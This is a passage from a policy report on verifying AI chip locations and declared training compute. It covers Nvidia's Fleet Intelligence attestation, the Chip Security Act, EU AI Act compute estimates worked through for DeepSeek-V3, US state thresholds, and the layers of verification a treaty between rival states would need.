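According to Nvidia's *Reports*, Fleet Intelligence can produce an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which any third party can verify. The inspector's work is then mostly clerical, since they check the signature with standard software, match the serial numbers to the supplier's list, and look for failed checks and unexpected locations. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* says the report also records when the operator enrolled each machine and when anyone removed it. If 60 servers were removed from the inventory a month after delivery, the inspector should ask to see them.

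The signature shows that Nvidia's service produced the report and that nobody has edited it since, but the report may still be incomplete. An operator can limit a report to one site or to machines with a certain tag, which can leave out a whole room without any forgery. The inspector should choose the settings or watch somebody choose them, then compare the report's total with the supplier's sales records.

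The inspector should also not treat a pass as proof of location, because Nvidia describes it as a check on the chip's authenticity and configuration. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report from December 2025, cites an Nvidia official who said the location software would communicate with Nvidia's servers and be about as accurate as other internet-based services. It is unclear whether the chip signs the replies that Nvidia times to estimate location. If it doesn't, a relay computer in the right country might be able to reply in its place. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

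A non-specialist can use these reports without understanding the cryptography, but has to trust the people and equipment behind them.

| What the inspector trusts | How it could fail | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | Nvidia certifies a key that is not in a genuine chip | A false pass that outsiders would struggle to detect |
| The secrecy of the key | Somebody extracts the key from a chip | Another machine can impersonate that chip, even from another country |
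| The landmark servers | An intruder changes the recorded times | A chip in China can appear to be in Singapore |
| The checking software | It contains an error, or somebody has altered it | A wrong pass, fail or location |

In 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with home-made equipment that cost less than $1,000. The keys were not Nvidia's, but a smuggler of Nvidia chips would have the physical access that the attack required. Each Nvidia chip has its own key, so a thief who extracted one could impersonate only that chip. Anyone who stole Nvidia's root key could certify any number of fake chips.

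Nvidia also runs the service that checks the chips it sold, which is a conflict of interest. BIS could rely less on Nvidia by running its own landmarks and sending its own challenges. An automatic check would be harder for a local manager to influence, which is an advantage in light of the Taiwanese case.

### False alarms and published error rates

Nvidia's location checks appear to have no published error rates. Avellar mentions a successful but rudimentary prototype on H100 chips but doesn't give figures for how often it was wrong. A useful trial would use chips at known addresses in several countries and have a team try to disguise where some of them were.

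Even a low rate of false alarms could create a lot of work. If 100,000 chips each have one check a day and 0.1% of the checks fail for innocent reasons, inspectors get

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a day.

Grunewald's 70 site visits a month could not clear these cases. A clerk could dismiss most of them by repeating the check the next day, if the faults were temporary.

Some chips disappear because they break and are replaced. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 450 chips a year to ordinary faults. An inspector could ask for the repair order and the serial number of the replacement. If an operator reported 5% of its chips as broken, an engineer should examine some of them.

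### Chips that send no report

A chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected to a network. Avellar points out that the method is therefore of little use during shipping and storage, when smugglers often divert chips. The replicas in Company-1's warehouses were in boxes, and real servers in those boxes would not have responded either.

A supplier could set a deadline. For instance, it could require customers to switch on each server within 30 days of delivery and withhold further deliveries until they did. Flying Tiger's B300 servers contained Blackwell chips, a generation that supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence. A 30-day deadline would not have kept the first 66 in Taiwan, but their silence might have warned Supermicro before the last delivery. (Nvidia released the service generally only in May 2026.)

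Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older A100, H100 and H200 chips, but it offers attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. An inspector who receives a Fleet Intelligence report on H200s therefore has to trust ordinary software. The prototype suggests that signed location checks are possible on chips of the H200's generation, and the Nvidia official told Reuters that the company was examining options for older chips.

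An operator could also decline to install the agent. Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made the software unlikely to be much use against smuggling. That criticism was fair while participation was voluntary. If a supplier or regulator makes participation compulsory, a missing report becomes grounds for a visit, even though it does not show where the chip is.

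A chip's location does not show who is using it. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* describes a server that stays in the same room while its operator rents it first to an authorised customer and then to somebody else. The location report would be the same both times. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia "counted every one" of the GPUs there. Even a correct count would not show whether Chinese companies were renting the chips.

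### Nvidia's requirements in November 2026

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that by November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. At that point Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

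On 30 November Nvidia widened the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes the company as saying the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites. The requirement might not have applied to Flying Tiger, a server trader.

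The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia has not published how many GPUs it should cover, so outsiders cannot calculate the share. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia gave no timetable for the new requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who do not comply.

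Some sellers seem willing to accept the software. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a branch in Malaysia, said his company would adopt it if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He was more worried about the new export licences, which even honest customers who had passed background checks would now need.

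### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of what it requires differ. Avellar quotes a passage calling for "mechanisms that implement location verification" using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, reports that the committee's version does not force companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off switch. That version could accept existing security practices,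 and the Commerce Secretary could waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness.

Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the version now attached to the annual defence bill would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The "or" could allow the Commerce Department to accept a list of serial numbers as inventory monitoring. A company could then comply without timing any signals, and a smuggler could defeat the check with copied serial-number stickers. If the department instead required signed replies from working chips, a smuggler would have to keep the chips in place, extract their keys or compromise the checking system.

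The bill was not yet law in early December. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published the same day, the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing at up to 65%. Scott's approval presumably raises those odds. As of November, the administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

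### Objections from industry and China

Eastland recalls that an industry group including Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's software has since weakened the doubt about feasibility, at least for customers who cooperate. The objection that tracking is untested still has some force, because there is no public evidence of how well the software performs against an operator trying to deceive it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated locating chips by reply time as highly feasible but relatively imprecise, with an estimated timeline of two to four years.

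China objects on security grounds. Its cybersecurity agency has asked Nvidia whether the company's chips contain backdoors that would give the United States access, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia denies that they do, and software experts told Reuters that location checks are possible without making chips less secure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that, unlike a hidden backdoor, the location software would be open to inspection and under the owner's control. Jacobs notes that Nvidia's software cannot switch off a GPU or change how it works.

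These answers deal with sabotage better than with surveillance. A Chinese company may not want an American supplier to know where its chips are, even if the software does exactly what Nvidia claims. The company's engineers can read the agent's published source code, but it doesn't show them the firmware or the circuits that hold the key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into chips. This problem would matter even more if rival states used such checks to monitor what each other's chips compute.

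## Checking a declared amount of training compute

A chip's signed report about its identity need not show how long the chip spent training a particular model. In the European Union, developers have to calculate a model's training compute themselves. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

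The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when developers must notify the Commission, what to count as training compute and how to estimate it. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### When a developer must notify

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model's training compute crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, or once it knows that it will. Developers usually know in advance, because they have to set aside chips and time for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of general data. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before pre-training starts. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute use, even after release, because later training counts towards the same model's total.

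The notification gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how the developer calculated it. Developers submit it through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk, but they must supply evidence, and their duties continue while the Commission decides. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

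The estimate may be wrong by up to 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true amount could be 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and the estimate would still be acceptable. By the same arithmetic, a model could be on either side of the threshold if its developer reports anything between

10²⁵ ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 10²⁵ ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers must use their best judgement, so they are not allowed to understate their compute by 30% on purpose. But an inspector would find it hard to prove that a developer had chosen 8.0 × 10²⁴ because it was convenient.

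### What the developer has to count

As a general rule, developers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what falls on each side.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later training of the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training text written by a model), including text the developer discards | Yes |
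| Earlier training of a model whose weights the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Exploratory research that only teaches the staff something | No |
| Training a "parent" model, whose outputs the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No |
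| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

An exploratory run counts toward the declared training compute only if the developer reuses its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in the final model. A checker can't tell from the electricity bill whether the run counts, because the bill would be the same either way.

The exception for parent models leaves a large gap. A developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a private parent model, use that model to train a smaller one, and count only the compute used to train the smaller model and to generate the private data it learned from.

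### Two estimation formulas

Developers may use any method that meets the error margin, and the Commission describes two. The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U,

where C is the training compute.

| Quantity | Meaning | Records that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of chips | Asset register, cloud contract |
| L | Duration of use, in seconds | Job logs, invoices |
| H | Peak speed of each chip, in FLOP/s | Manufacturer's data sheet |
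| U | Utilisation, the average share of the peak speed that the chips achieved | Logs of training speed, engineering measurements |

If the number of chips changed during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

Utilisation is the easiest of the four to misread. Nvidia's usual monitoring command displays a "GPU utilisation" percentage, but this is the share of time in which the chip was doing any work. It can show 98% while the chip does arithmetic at a third of its peak speed. Using that 98% in the formula would nearly triple the estimate.

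The architecture-based formula counts the operations that the model's design requires. For many language models this is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

P is the number of parameters, or weights. D is the number of training tokens, which are pieces of text a few characters long. To process a token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

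A checker can use the saved model file to confirm P, the number of parameters. Confirming D, the number of tokens processed in training, requires the training configuration or the logs that show how many tokens the model processed at each step. The size of the dataset is not enough, because a developer may go through it repeatedly. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

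The Commission offers this version of the formula only for dense models, in which every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of them, so P should be the number of active parameters.

### DeepSeek-V3 calculated both ways

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the V3 language model in December 2024. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough figures to try both methods. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is

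6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, counting an hour for each chip. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same peak arithmetic speed, about 990 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits. Had the chips run at that speed throughout, they would have done

2.664 × 10⁶ h × 3,600 s/h × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

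The two estimates agree if utilisation was 3.3 ÷ 9.5, or about 35%.

To give some idea of whether that is realistic, the table applies the same calculation to three other models, all dense. The chip-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and its token count is the one Meta published. The figures for Apertus and Olmo come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

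| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Million chip-hours | 6 × P × D | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.664 (H800) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 30.84 (H100) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 34% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | About 6 (H200) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 29% |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | About 1.38 (H100) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 24% |

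DeepSeek's 35% is similar to Meta's result. The lower figures for Apertus and Olmo could reflect less efficient training, or their chip-hours could include stages that the token counts leave out.

Comparing the two estimates is a good way to catch gross errors. A clerk who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU threshold. That would require the chips to run at about 630% utilisation, so the clerk could see that something was wrong without knowing what a mixture-of-experts model is.

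A wrong guess about utilisation is harder to notice. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, and applying that to V3's pre-training gives 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the architecture-based estimate is right, the true amount is about 31% lower, and the figure based on 50% utilisation would fall just outside the permitted margin.

DeepSeek spent another 119,000 chip-hours training V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 on post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. This brings the total to 2.788 million chip-hours and, at the same utilisation, the estimate to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the EU threshold, so on these figures V3 would not have required a notification.

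### What the agreement leaves open

Agreement between the two estimates shows that the declared chips could have done the declared training in the declared time. It is much weaker evidence that they did, because every figure came from DeepSeek.

The figures are also less independent than they look. DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2.664 million chip-hours. This suggests the company multiplied a measured rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours in its job logs. If so, a wrong token count would change both estimates by the same proportion, and the implied utilisation would still be 35%.

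A developer can even produce perfect agreement by accident. If its engineers calculate U by dividing the architecture-based estimate by the chips' peak output, as in the calculation above, the hardware formula will return that same estimate. The comparison is a test only if they measure U separately.

Training on other hardware would not appear in either calculation. DeepSeek describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s. If part of the work took place on a second cluster, an inspector who checked the hours on the first would still find them correct. The figures also exclude earlier experiments, as DeepSeek discloses, though much of that research would not count under the EU rules anyway.

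Omitted runs on the same cluster are a bigger problem. In a year, 2,048 chips provide

2,048 × 8,760 ≈ 17.9 million chip-hours,

and V3 used only 16% of that. At the same utilisation, the other 84% would be enough for about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the threshold. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek did this, and it had plenty of other uses for the chips, including research and serving customers. But a checker would need records of the whole year, not just the two months of V3's training, to rule it out.

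Regulators could also judge from a model's capabilities whether its declared compute seems too low. This would have misled them about V3, which, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, performed at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B after about an eleventh of the chip-hours. The paper acknowledges doubts about DeepSeek's figures but attributes much of the difference to more efficient design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that a later model matches leading closed models on many reasoning measures, and a regulator who inferred its compute from those scores could make the same mistake.

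### The $5.6 million claim

V3 became famous for its training cost, which DeepSeek put at $5.576 million, or 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Many readers still took it as the full cost of developing V3.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, countered in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. Both figures could be right, since they measure different things. The second and third rows below use a rough guess of $30,000 per chip, and the second also assumes a chip life of four years.

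| What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Renting the chips for the official training at $2 an hour | $5.6 million |
| Loss in value of purchased chips over the same hours | About $2.4 million |
| Buying the 2,048 chips | About $61 million |
| All hardware in the company's history (SemiAnalysis) | Well over $500 million |

DeepSeek says it owns the cluster, so there may never have been an invoice for $5.6 million. An auditor could confirm that the declared GPU-hours multiplied by $2 come to that figure, and check that $2 an hour was a reasonable market price. At $3 an hour, the same training would have cost $8.4 million. The cost claim is therefore poor evidence of the compute unless the auditor can also verify the hours.

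In September 2025, Nature published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1, its reasoning model. DeepSeek reported that training R1 took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price of $2 per chip-hour. These figures cover only the stages added to V3's base model, which R1 starts from. A declaration under the EU rules would have to include the base model's training too, for a total of about 2.93 million chip-hours.

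In material published with the Nature paper, DeepSeek also acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them for preparatory experiments with smaller models. This is consistent with the V3 figures, which excluded such work, but it shows that a declaration about 2,048 H800s can be accurate and still leave out other hardware.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that V3's pre-training data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberate use of synthetic data. If that is correct, no compute for generating data needs to be added to the pre-training total. Post-training is less clear because DeepSeek used an R1-series model to help train V3, and under the EU rules the compute for generating private training data would count. DeepSeek does not say whether its 5,000 post-training hours include this compute, but the amount would probably have to be huge to bring V3 near the threshold.

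### Records that a financial auditor could check

Suppose a financial auditor had to test V3's declared 2.788 million chip-hours without any help from an engineer.

If the developer had rented the chips, the auditor could start with the cloud invoices. These normally show the type of chip, the dates and the hours billed, and the auditor could ask the cloud company directly to confirm them. At $2 an hour, payments of about $5.6 million should also appear in the bank statements. Customers often pay for reserved chips that sit idle, so the invoices would give a maximum for the hours used at that supplier. The auditor could look for undeclared suppliers by searching the payment ledger for other cloud companies.

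The developer's asset register should show how many chips it owned and when it bought them. The auditor would also have to ask about related companies, which is a routine part of an audit. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, reportedly built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted their export, and those chips might not appear in DeepSeek's own register.

The auditor could also check the site's electricity bill, as in an export audit. With eight chips to a server, 2.788 million chip-hours are 348,500 server-hours. At 70% of a maximum 10.2 kilowatts, they would use

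348,500 h × 10.2 kW × 0.7 ≈ 2.5 million kWh,

or about $250,000 worth at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. A bill for a tenth of that would be hard to reconcile with the declaration. If the bill was four times as high, the site must have done something else as well. The electricity company could not tell the auditor what that was, because a cluster that answers customers' questions can use as much energy as one that trains a model.

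Job logs fill part of that gap. Large clusters use scheduling software that records who started each job, when it ran and on how many chips. The auditor could add up the chip-hours for V3, then check that the log accounts for the rest of the cluster's time. In 30 days, 2,048 chips provide about 1.47 million chip-hours. If the log lists 1.1 million chip-hours of training, research, customer service and repairs, the auditor should ask what the chips were doing for the other 370,000 or so.

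A developer can edit its own logs, and its engineers can give jobs any name they like. The declared total is harder to falsify if it has to be consistent with invoices and electricity bills from outside companies. An auditor appointed before training began could also arrange to receive a daily copy of the log, so that any later changes to those entries could be found by comparing the two versions.

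An auditor can sometimes use confirmed chip-hours to tell whether a model crossed the threshold, without knowing the chips' utilisation. An H100 or H800 running at its full 16-bit speed needs about 2.8 million hours to do 10²⁵ FLOP. No chip exceeds its peak speed, so fewer hours on these chips would rule out a 16-bit training run of that size.

| Utilisation | Million chip-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP at 16 bits | At 8 bits |
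|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 35% | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The Commission could publish such a table for every common chip. An auditor could then clear any developer whose confirmed hours were below the first row. At 16 bits, V3's 2.788 million hours would pass, just under the exact limit of 2.806 million. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and the H800 is about twice as fast at 8 bits, which lowers the limit to about 1.4 million hours. V3 would exceed that limit, so the auditor would have to call an engineer.

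### Judgements that require a specialist

The engineer would first have to establish which number formats the developer used. Unlike the TPP measure in US export controls, the EU counts every operation equally, whatever its bit length, but the peak speed in the hardware formula still has to match the format. If V3 had done all its arithmetic at 8 bits, its utilisation would have been about 17%, not 35%. V3 actually used a mixture of formats, so the engineer would have to work out how much of the training ran in each. The architecture-based formula avoids this difficulty because it does not involve the chip's speed.

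An engineer can also test utilisation directly. DeepSeek's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens means that each chip processed about 1,540 tokens a second. The engineer could run a short stretch of the same training on the same type of cluster and check whether each chip reaches roughly that speed. If each chip processed 3,000 tokens a second instead, the declared hours would have been enough for about twice as many tokens.

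The six-operations formula leaves out the work a model does to compare each token with the other tokens in a text, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission treats this work as negligible if the model's number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. This looks like a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whom the Commission cites, apply the test to the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token, which is typically in the thousands. A model with a billion parameters easily passes the Commission's version even if it trains on texts of a million tokens, although the omitted work could then be many times larger than the work the formula counts.

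Then the specialist has to decide which runs belong to the model. The job log may list a run as "research" even though the final model started from the weights that run produced. An engineer could trace the model back through earlier runs by comparing saved copies of the weights. If the logs identify the files, a clerk could help by checking whether each run loaded the file that the previous run saved.

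Synthetic data can hide a considerable amount of compute. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a developer used a model with 37 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion private tokens, and kept only the best one trillion for training. The generation would take

2 × 37 × 10⁹ × 10 × 10¹² ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP,

or 22% of V3's pre-training. A checker who looked only at the finished dataset would count a tenth of it. The Commission wants the discarded text included, so the developer would have to keep records of what it threw away.

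The auditor still has to assess the engineer's work, but could at least ask whether the declared utilisation was measured or assumed, and why any jobs in the log were missing from the total.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal questions later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, possibly because the office sent them in batches.

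Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but described the subject as safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably the better guide to who received which questions.

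None of these accounts mentions a request for job logs, electricity bills or other evidence of training compute. The threshold still mattered, because developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, writes that the AI Office expects companies to have checked for themselves whether their models meet the criteria. A developer that had underestimated its compute might therefore have answered the shorter set of questions without anyone noticing.

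The AI Office would have trouble checking many estimates in depth. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though the Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model, but testing a model's abilities does not reveal how many FLOP went into it. The office's new whistleblower tool may be more useful, since an employee could report a training run that the developer left out.

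No public dispute over a declared compute figure seems to have arisen by early December. The requests were not findings that anyone had broken the law. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. *Article 52* of the Act, which the European Commission has put online, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders could use a list of names to notice a missing model, but not to check declared compute.

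The threshold may change, as a note in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review. Raising it would mean fewer notifications, but developers near the new threshold would have to answer the same questions about utilisation and omitted runs.

### Thresholds and audits in three US states

California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. At 35% utilisation, that is about 80 million hours on an H100, or $160 million at $2 an hour. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, counts integer as well as floating-point operations, including those used for later training and other substantial changes to the model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's definitions.

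| | Threshold | Heaviest duties fall on | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of models with systemic risk | No routine audit of the compute figure |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Not compulsory |
| New York, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Apparently not compulsory |
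| Illinois, 2025 and 2026 bills | More than $100 million of computing in one bill | Developers above the threshold | Every year in another bill |

An accountant can check the revenue test from a company's accounts. The compute test is harder to check, and neither state appears to require developers to file a FLOP estimate like the one the Commission receives. A developer decides for itself whether it has crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how far outside evaluators helped assess a model's risks, but those evaluators don't have to look at invoices or job logs.

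HB 3506, a 2025 Illinois bill, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year to report on whether they had followed their own safety protocols. SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill, used a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. Accountants would find that easier to test than a FLOP threshold, but they would have to agree on whether to use rent, depreciation or purchase price. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If rents doubled, a developer could reach the threshold with half as much training compute.

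An audit of safety protocols could still miss an underestimate of compute, because a developer that wrongly puts itself below the threshold doesn't have to hire an auditor. A state could close this gap by requiring every developer that uses more than, say, 10 million chip-hours a year to have an auditor confirm its total, even if the developer believes none of its models has crossed the threshold.

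## Verification between rival states

An export auditor can ask an electricity company, a landlord or a bank for independent evidence, and a court can punish anyone who lies. Under a treaty between rival states, the suspect may be the government itself, which could order the electricity company to falsify a bill or tell the police to keep inspectors away from a building. The government also controls the declared sites, so inspectors see only the rooms it opens.

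A state may also have honest reasons to refuse access, because a data centre can hold a company's models, its customers' messages and military work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance would make them less secure. The paper rates rules on computation in data centres as impossible to verify now, but possible after five years of serious effort. No treaty of this kind is in force, so the systems described below are proposals.

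### What a treaty would need to verify

Baker and colleagues used published research and interviews with 18 experts to work out how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, defined as using thousands of high-end chips for several months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days at 35% utilisation would do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the EU's threshold. Limiting the rules to large-scale AI spares owners of ordinary computers from inspection, but the researchers acknowledge that a powerful model might be dangerous even in a small deployment.

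A verifier, the party doing the checking, has to establish four things:

- The state really did the training or other work it declared.
- That work followed the rules, for instance because the model passed a required safety test.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no undeclared data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three but a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will hide a data centre, and the whole system is only about 20% effective.

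### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each a set of similar methods that together address all four points. A complete layer could verify compliance by itself, with the others as backups. The researchers do not sort the layers by expertise, so the last column is a suggestion.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | What a non-specialist could do |
|---|---|---|---|
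| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they used | The rival state may not trust the chips' makers | Read a pass or fail |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data travelling between machines, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | Check that taps and cables are in place |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Imprecise | Read meters and check seals |
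| Whistleblower programmes | Staff meet inspectors regularly and can report violations in confidence | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Run the meetings |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between staff | Some people lie well | Ask prepared questions |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states cannot easily confirm the findings | Little, as this is work for intelligence officers |

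Chips that can sign statements about themselves are already on sale, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand attack by a determined state. If the chips proved insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some taps and sensors can be added to existing machines, which avoids this expense.

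A state with a large enough fleet could hide a banned project within the sensors' measurement error. If a state declares a million chips and the power readings leave 1% of their work unexplained, that 1% equals the output of 10,000 chips, twice as many as in the example above.

The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, those for Llama 3 list 529, and those for Gemini list 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is

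1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%.

With a team of 30, the figure falls to 26%. A state could lower it further by choosing those 30 for their loyalty and watching them closely. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over much of the engineering, so future projects may have fewer potential witnesses.

### Ten methods sorted by expertise

Wasil and colleagues group ten verification methods by how much cooperation they require. Some need no cooperation from the suspected state, some need its permission for a visit, and some need an agreement on how companies make chips. This section sorts them by the expertise they require, which gives a different order, and starts with the methods that depend least on engineers.

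| Method | Part for a trained generalist | Part for a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Financial intelligence | Follow large or unusual payments | Little |
| Customs data | Compare imports with declared sites | Identify unfamiliar chips |
| Whistleblowers | Receive reports and protect sources | Judge technical claims |
| Data-centre inspections | Count chips and match identifiers | Read activity logs, look for tampering |
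| Chip-factory inspections | Count machines and measure floor space | Calculate possible output |
| Satellite images | Compare sites with the declared list | Interpret heat and construction |
| Energy monitoring | Compare consumption with declarations | Convert energy into FLOP |
| Inspections of AI developers | Interview staff about safety procedures | Read code and training records |
| Chip location tracking | Compare reported and declared locations | Design and test the tracking |
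| Reporting by the chips | Receive alerts | Design the firmware and investigate alerts |

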